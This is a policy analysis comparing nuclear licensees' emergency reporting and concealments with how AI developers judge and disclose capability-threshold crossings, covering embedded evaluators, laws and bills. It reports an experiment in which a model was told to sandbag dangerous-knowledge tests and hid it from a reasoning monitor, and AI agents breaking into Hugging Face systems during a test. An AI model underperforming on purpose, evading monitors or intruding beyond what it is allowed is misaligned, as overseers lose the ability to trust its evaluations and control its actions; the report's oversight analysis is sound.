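Hokuriku admitted the event on 15 March 2007, nearly eight years later. The Japan Times' *Try learning from a critical mistake* (2007) reports that NISA had given power companies until the end of that month to investigate their own pasts for falsified data and hidden accidents. The order followed earlier revelations, including false cooling-water data at a TEPCO plant. According to an Associated Press report in Dawn, *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*, TEPCO would probably escape punishment for its old falsifications because the three-year time limit had passed. A company in that position has less to lose by confessing, which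 may be one reason the reviews produced so many admissions.

Japan Press Weekly's *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations* (2007) says that power companies had reported 97 cases of irregularity and concealment at nuclear plants by the end of March. One was an accidental chain reaction at a TEPCO reactor that lasted seven and a half hours. Before these disclosures, the number of known cases was a very poor guide to the actual number.

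NISA ordered Hokuriku to shut Shika 1 for checks (World Nuclear News, *Shika 1 ordered to shut down*, 2007). Control rods had also slipped at other Japanese reactors, and TEPCO had changed its procedure after one such event in 1993 without telling anyone else. Japan Press Weekly (2007) argues that sharing that information could have prevented the accident at Shika.

Nobody outside the company promptly compared what the reactor had done with what the plant had reported. Sending an inspector alone might not have been enough, because TEPCO faked the operation of an emergency cooling pump during a government inspection in 1992. The problem continued after the embarrassment of 2002 and 2007. Ten days before the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, TEPCO admitted that it had failed to inspect 33 pieces of equipment at Fukushima No. 1, according to Eco-Business' *Power company failed to maintain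 safety checks*. The records falsely showed thorough inspections.

By contrast, NRC inspectors took only eight days to discover the much less serious drain-down that staff concealed at Quad Cities. That is encouraging, but one discovered case can't show how many concealments inspectors have missed.

### Audits of reporting

Official reviews of the NRC add only limited evidence on how fully operators report. In 2013 GAO described how the agency gives plant managers incentives to identify, report and correct safety concerns. It also noted that NRC staff use professional judgement at several stages, including in deciding whether a concern counts as a finding, and that the agency knew of differences in the results. The number of findings therefore depends partly on who is inspecting, as Feinstein's work would suggest.

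The NRC also checks each year whether the performance data that plants submit are reliable. It counts the indicators that crossed a threshold after a licensee corrected its data, plus those that NRC staff formally judged to be discrepant, and expects fewer than three. In 2013 one indicator crossed a threshold. This is mildly reassuring, but the test can miss sizeable errors. If the licensee in the earlier example, with 188 successes in 200 drill opportunities, had counted eight failures as successes, its corrected score would still be green.

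The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2023) audited how the NRC investigates significant events, and the same office also produced the *Audit of NRC's Emergency Preparedness Program*. Both audits are about the agency's own work, not how faithfully licensees declare emergencies. To measure that, an auditor would have to sample shifts and search the plant's records for emergencies, including on days when nobody declared one.

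### How much trust US declarations deserve

The evidence is fairly good for emergencies that people outside the shift crew can see. There is almost no direct evidence on whether operators report a small leak or a short fire that only the crew knows about. The French results are a reason to suspect that reporting is less complete when fewer people are paying attention.

Among the NRC's checks, the evidence is strongest for resident inspectors. They exposed a concealment at Quad Cities, although some of the credit may belong to whoever supplied the information they followed up. Outside monitoring also seems to make managers more candid. Reviews after events have helped correct late declarations, but they are much less useful for finding emergencies that were never declared. The data link has no comparable success on record, and the benefit of drills is that they improve operators' skill.

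Without relying on Feinstein's disputed assumptions, the NRC could estimate how many missed emergencies its inspectors fail to find. Two inspectors could search the same plant records separately. If one found 10 missed emergencies, the other found 8, and 4 were on both lists, the second inspector would have found 40 per cent of the first one's cases. If the second inspector also found about 40 per cent of all missed emergencies, the total would be about 20. This estimate would be too low if both inspectors tended to overlook the same difficult cases, and it would leave out emergencies that left no record. It would still be better than assuming that inspectors had found every missed emergency.

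The NRC's 2026 inspection cuts apply across the industry. If the NRC had cut inspections at half of the plants first, researchers could have compared reporting at the two groups, as Hausman did with ownership.

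## How AI developers decide and announce a threshold crossing

Nuclear operators declare emergencies using action levels that the NRC has approved, under deadlines set by law. Developers of advanced AI have much more freedom. They write their own capability thresholds, decide whether a model has reached one, and largely choose when to tell anyone.

Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed is also harder for an AI developer than for a nuclear plant. A plant usually meets an emergency action level because something has happened, such as a pipe starting to leak, and instruments often show it. A model reaches a capability threshold when it becomes able to do something, even if it has never done it. The developer therefore has to test for the ability, and a low score may mean only that the testers gave the model the wrong tools or instructions.

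### Who writes the thresholds and who decides

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors. Anthropic's specialists assess the models in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the trust.

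OpenAI follows its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff run automated tests with cutoff scores chosen in advance, called indicative thresholds, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence, such as trials with experts. A score above the cutoff doesn't determine the finding, because the group weighs everything it knows about the model. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and makes all final decisions, with or without the group's advice, though the board can reverse those decisions.

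The strength of that process depends on the people who run the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses "critical capability levels" and sets early-warning tests to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Internal governance bodies then review the response. Google also aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with.

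At a nuclear plant, a shift manager many ranks below the chief executive makes the first declaration, using a list of emergency conditions. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether a threshold has been crossed. The chief executive has the authority to stop the work, but is also responsible for the company's revenue and release dates, and so has an unusually large stake in the answer.

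### When AI automates AI research

All three companies have a threshold for models that can do AI research themselves. If such models sped up progress enough, new dangers could appear faster than people could test for them.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, and Risk Reports with outside review |
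| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, automation level (2025) | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Very strong protection against theft, and a reasoned safety case before large-scale internal use |

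Anthropic's "doubled in speed" means that developers make two normal years of progress in one. If in a normal year they use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, the gain in a year is 9 × 9 = 81. The company compares the speed of progress with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

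In July Anthropic also decided that a doubling of pace due to AI tools doesn't count as a crossing if overall progress isn't accelerating. This could happen if progress would have slowed to half its old speed without the tools, but they brought it back up to the old speed. The rule fits the aim of catching runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could be doing a large share of the company's research before the company declares anything.

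The evidence for these judgements has become more subjective as models have improved. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, which was fully automating a junior researcher's work. The company asked 16 staff, and none believed that the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic (2026) announced that the model had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

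Anthropic's researchers probably know better than anyone what Claude can do for them, but they work for the company, and many own shares in it. A survey of 16 people is a reasonable way to learn whether a model is far from the threshold, but it isn't reliable enough to settle a close case.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy, including this threshold. It clarified the new definition in April and changed it again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions seem to be honest attempts at a difficult definition.

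OpenAI relies more on tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports five evaluations of research ability for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In one, Astra had to solve 41 bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It scored 78 per cent, below the indicative threshold for High. The other four tests covered writing fast code for OpenAI's hardware, training a small language model, improving an existing model, and data-science competitions. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached High.

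The High threshold describes a model's effect on the whole research staff, which none of these tests measures directly. Someone has to judge whether a model that solves most of those bugs helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. An outsider with the same scores could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

The 2026 post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the Critical threshold because its test waits for several months of evidence and so comes late. At five times the 2024 speed, seven months produce about three years' worth of progress. The framework also doesn't define "several months" or a "generational" improvement, whereas a nuclear plant's emergency action level for a leak sets a waiting time of exactly 15 minutes. The post's criticism applies mainly to the measure of speed. OpenAI can also declare a crossing without waiting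 under the other criterion, a superhuman research agent, but it has not published a test for such an agent.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, which included better protection against theft and filters to block dangerous questions about weapons. A model would cross the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It announced that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not found that the model had crossed the threshold. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the plans written with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those written with only the internet.

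Anthropic's decision resembles NEI's rule for a single fire alarm, which tells staff to declare an emergency if they can't confirm or rule out a fire in time. Declaring when in doubt is a good rule when a missed danger does much more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI follows it too, treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution after Astra exceeded the marks on three of OpenAI's four tests for that level.

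Anthropic could take the precaution and still deploy the model because the safeguards were ready. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed the threshold, as long as the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and the company had checked that the model needed nothing stronger. If crossing the threshold had required a halt, Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to look for evidence that the model was safe.

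Eight days earlier, on 14 May, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic could make the change without outside approval, whereas a nuclear licensee would have needed the NRC's.

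The company announced its decision on the day it released the model, so outsiders could not respond beforehand, and none had the authority to overrule the decision. The announcement also did not establish whether or when the model had crossed the threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra: a Critical rating

OpenAI's framework rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first gave this rating to Astra.

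| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused some training after its AI agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 7 August | Published that conclusion and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
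| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The first notice, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), appeared the day after the company reached its conclusion and almost four weeks before release. This was more useful than an announcement on release day because it gave governments and software companies time to prepare. OpenAI also said it would work with government agencies to test the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got Astra first, with wider access planned within days.

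However, OpenAI was already training and testing Astra internally when it published the notice, and the results behind the conclusion had come in "over the past few days". OpenAI's approach started the clock when the company reached that conclusion, whereas the NRC's rule would have started it when the first of those results reached someone qualified to interpret it.

The evidence for the rating was strong but still needed judgement. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, it had broken into a version that turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests, and Astra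 solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited those results to justify the lower rating, but it chose the higher one.

The framework's requirement to halt development was less clear in practice. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, but continued smaller training runs and work that met the new security rules. The formal finding came only on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so the halt never had to take effect as a separate step.

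This is defensible, because a total stop would also have halted work on making Astra safer, and OpenAI tightened its controls before it was certain that it had to. But outsiders could not compare what OpenAI did with a Critical standard written beforehand. In the 2025 framework, the company had expected to update the document before any model became Critical. In mid-August, with Astra possibly at that level, OpenAI was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for training safety as work in progress.

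Some critics thought the declaration came late. Two weeks before the first notice about Astra, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (July 2026) that an internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in already seemed to meet the Critical criteria. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed. OpenAI later said that Astra was not involved in the break-in and that it had assessed its earlier models as High at most. Both sides were interpreting phrases such as "many hardened real-world critical systems". The break-in is evidence of serious ability, but one compromised company doesn't establish the "many" that the first condition requires. The second condition is a closer call, and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide it.

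### Claude Mythos 5.2: a threshold not crossed

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged that it had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold. A model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's perhaps few hundred leading specialists to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19. Anthropic had last revised the definition in May.

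When a shift manager at a nuclear plant decides that a leak is below the limit for declaring an emergency, the licensee doesn't publish its reasons. AI developers often publish their reasons for deciding that a new model hasn't crossed a threshold in the model's system card, so outsiders can check them for mistakes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

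One reason for doubt is that nobody can safely run the real test, which would be to build the weapon, so developers use substitutes. OpenAI has a similar Critical threshold and checked Astra against it with four prediction tasks. In one, which involves harmless viruses used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. OpenAI calls its marks preliminary and admits that they are hard to set. It based the marks for the three newest tasks partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If the experts had advised a mark of 0.5 for the gene-therapy task, Astra would have exceeded it.

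A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold therefore deserves less confidence than the same finding about a plant, where a pressure gauge can fail but doesn't read low because somebody is checking it.

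If Anthropic had decided the other way, its policy would have required it to apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers about them. The policy also recommends that, at this level, the whole industry adopt security that can resist well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic does not promise to do so alone.

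The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, so it could have challenged the judgement indirectly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still have made the decision.

There is also a gap for models that Anthropic uses internally but does not release. It promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but only for risks from automated research or from a model acting against its developers' intentions. An internal model that crossed only the biology threshold would not trigger this promise. The regular Risk Reports cover an internal model only when Anthropic determines that it could add significant risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

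### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own framework, and therefore California law, by releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

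OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy and was confident it had complied with the law.

The framework's text mostly supports the complaint. Its table of safeguards for a High cyber model includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy are in the next column, which explains the risk. OpenAI's reading fits the safeguard's purpose, because a model that can't work alone is less likely to cause harm alone. But another table suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any category. That table lists only "potential"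 responses, with this one under autonomy, so it doesn't settle the question either.

The complaint would also need proof that OpenAI had used the model internally on a large scale without adequate safeguards, and outsiders don't have the records to show this. The fairest conclusion is that OpenAI departed from the plain wording of its framework, though not necessarily from its intention. OpenAI still seems to hold its interpretation, since the Astra system card attributes the need for internal safeguards to the model's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously".

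The argument resembles that of a licensee that withdraws an event report because it now reads the rule differently. Few people would have objected if OpenAI had clarified the condition before it had a model to release. Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when a company explains an ambiguity only after the plain reading has become inconvenient.

### What the law requires

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but governments have since attached legal duties to them. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union.

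| Law | What the developer must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The same office, or a suitable authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
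| New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, taking effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after learning of the incident |
| EU AI Act | That a model meets the law's threshold for computing power | European Commission | Two weeks |
| EU code of practice | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | The Commission's AI Office | Normally by the time of release |
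| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

None of these laws requires a company to report an event just because a model has crossed the company's capability threshold. California's law comes closest, because a developer that found a dangerous new ability in an internal model should mention it in its regular summaries. The state's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

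The EU requires developers to give notice when the computation used to train a model reaches a threshold, currently 10²⁵ operations. Like the number of power sources at a nuclear plant, this is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The risk report under the EU's code of practice is more informative, because developers have to explain in it which level of risk the model has reached. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it, and following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

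Suppose a developer finds on 1 March that an unreleased model can do all the work of its research staff, and nobody has been hurt. California might learn of this from a summary by June. New York's incident rule would not apply. The EU's AI Office might learn nothing until the developer prepared to release the model. A developer following Anthropic's policy would have to publish an analysis by 31 March, so in this case the voluntary commitment is faster than the law.

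SB 53's more important effect may be that it gives companies' promises some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds, and it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow that framework. It also forbids materially false statements about compliance. Only California's attorney general can bring a case. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less or write more vaguely. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses legal requirements in separate documents. A company that does this may be able to keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces.

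### Compared with the nuclear duty

| | Nuclear licensee | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the threshold | Mostly the industry, with NRC approval | The developer, which can change it without outside approval |
| Start of the clock | When an indication is available to qualified staff | Usually when the developer reaches a conclusion or learns of an incident |
| Recipient | State and local authorities, then the NRC | Mostly the public, with risk summaries and incident reports to governments |
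| Consequence | Outside authorities prepare to protect people | The developer strengthens its own safeguards, and in some cases stops work |

When the clock starts is probably the easiest of these to change. AI developers can now delay indefinitely before it starts, which the NRC refused to let plants do with their 15-minute clock. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds for its tests, so a rule could require notice within a few days of a score above an indicative threshold, even if the company later decided that the model had not crossed the real one. Fifteen minutes would be far too short for evidence that takes days to interpret, and some notices would be false alarms. Developers might also respond by setting their indicative thresholds higher, so someone else would have to review them.

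Recipients differ in what they can do with an announcement. A county told of a General Emergency at a nuclear plant has an evacuation plan. A software company told that a model can break into its products can at least look for flaws, but few public bodies have planned how to respond if told that AI can do its own research.

Declaring can also hurt an AI developer more than a nuclear licensee. Declaring an Alert doesn't require a licensee to shut down its reactor. Under OpenAI's framework, a developer that finds a Critical ability should stop developing the model until it has good enough safeguards, and could lose its lead over competitors. In the earlier model of the operator's decision, this makes D, the loss from declaring, very large, while P, the penalty for a missed declaration, may be only a fine or bad publicity.

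Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safeguards. The company argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic should find it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold when doing so doesn't automatically halt development. But the admission also protects people less, unless governments or other developers act on it.

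## Checking AI developers' declarations

AI developers have the same conflict of interest as nuclear operators when they judge their own hazards, but the outside checks on them are newer and mostly voluntary. Until recently, outside experts often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst dangers may come from models a company uses only internally.

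### Evaluators inside the companies

The nearest equivalent to a resident inspector is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside an AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The six team members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

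A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out each organization's own terms. Transluce notes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

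| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | At least two at each site, permanently | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | The plant, its control room and its records | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
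| Company's control over reports | Cannot edit a finding | Can require some redactions | Can request redactions | Can request redactions, and nothing appears about internal-only models |
| Basis of access | Federal law | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement |

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a check on an AI developer's declaration. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that speed-up. METR could do this whether or not Anthropic had declared anything.

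However, readers cannot check METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so it would have been especially useful for other experts to see it. When an NRC inspector finds something ambiguous, specialists elsewhere in the agency can examine it even if the public can't.

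OpenAI's assessors have a different task. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce reviews OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

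These subjects are worthwhile, partly because a deceptive model could spoil a test of its abilities. But no assessor is assigned to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If OpenAI wrongly rated a model below Critical, an assessor might happen to notice, but only while checking something else.

Even then, Transluce might be unable to tell the public. An undeclared threshold crossing would most likely happen in a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about them. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could act on them, but it is part of the organisation that made the original decision.

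The limits on talking to staff are also a weakness. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

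OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Requiring confirmation also has a sensible purpose, since a single engineer may be mistaken. But the NRC found the concealed drain-down at Quad Cities by following up on information its inspectors got at the site. An OpenAI employee with similar information would have to tell the company about the conversation before it properly began.

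### Independence and payment

Some critics doubt that embedded evaluators can be a real check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. The NRC discourages its resident inspectors from socialising with plant employees to avoid such ties.

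METR's dependence on Anthropic's permission is the hardest of these problems to solve. METR could hire more people or move to another building, but it can't give itself a legal right to stay. The arrangement still has some value, because people would know if Anthropic ended METR's access after an unfavourable report, whereas they might not notice if a company quietly failed to declare a threshold crossing. That gives Anthropic some reason to tolerate criticism, though probably less when a great deal of money is at stake.

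Developers also differ in whether they pay their evaluators. OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that it named as an embedded evaluator in September. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed yet. It also says that evaluators should not depend financially on the companies they evaluate, a standard Accenture will find hard to meet.

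Nuclear licensees pay for much of their own inspection through NRC fees, so industry funding isn't necessarily a problem. But an AI developer that pays an evaluator directly can choose the evaluator, negotiate the scope of the evaluation and switch to another one, none of which a licensee can do with the NRC.

### Government inspectors

Members of Congress have proposed giving outside checks legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated.

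| Proposal | Who would check | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Withhold the approval that a developer would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
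| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | Block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

The SAFE AI Act is closest to the resident-inspector programme. Its evaluators would work for the government, and a developer could not dismiss them. They would test models before a developer used them internally, which is when an undeclared crossing matters most. A rule that applied only at release, like the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, could miss a model the developer kept for its own research.

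The bill would go further than nuclear regulation in one respect, by letting the commerce secretary block a model even if its developer considered it safe. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) defends this with the principle that "No industry gets to police itself". Nuclear operators don't entirely police themselves either, but they make the first emergency declaration, and the bill could leave that step to developers.

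The draft's main weakness is its timing. The emergency power to stop a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after first warning about it.

The political prospects are uncertain. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Republicans led the original FRONTIER Act, which required independent audits and incident reports, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. Jay Obernolte, the original bill's lead sponsor, has not formally joined the revised version.

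Safety advocates have criticized Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The bill usefully requires evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But the 72 hours begin when they complete their assessment, so an evaluator reluctant to upset a paying client could delay the report by taking longer to finish.

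The government may also act without a new law. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. This will put auditors in place much sooner than the bills could. How much the auditors achieve will depend on what they are allowed to see, whom they are allowed to tell, and whether a developer can replace an auditor it dislikes.

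### A data feed from AI companies

A plant's data link sends pressures and temperatures. For an AI company, the useful readings would be about what its models can do and how much of the research they carry out. The Institute for Progress, a think tank known as IFP, has drawn up a detailed list. It includes:

- how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, compared with those designed by people;
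- how often people review the work that AI does on each type of task;
- how far the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones;
- how the number of human researchers and their use of AI change over time.

These figures could reach outsiders before a developer declared anything. Suppose a company reported that AI designed 20 per cent of its experiments in March, 45 per cent in June and 80 per cent in September, while people reviewed fewer and fewer of them. That would be a good reason to ask the company how it had ruled out that AI could replace its research staff, although it would not prove that AI could do so.

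IFP wants companies to publish this information voluntarily. It would reserve legal requirements for areas like risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and the documents that describe how models should behave. It argues that competitors already understand the general technical figures and that the public interest in research automation outweighs commercial secrecy.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that Anthropic weighs these interests differently, at least for some of the evidence. In a voluntary system, the companies with most to hide could decline to take part, which is the same problem as with continuous transmission from nuclear plants. A confidential feed to the government would partly address the objection about competitors, though it would need good security.

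Two of the federal bills that IFP describes would make some reporting compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require a developer to submit periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The developer would have to submit these whether or not it had declared a threshold crossing, but because it would write them itself, they would contain its judgements instead of raw readings.

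The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require developers to report an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This is closer to a nuclear emergency action level than anything in the laws now in force, because an ability alone would trigger the duty, even if nobody was hurt. However, the developer would first have to decide that the acceleration was material, and if it never made that judgement, it would send no report.

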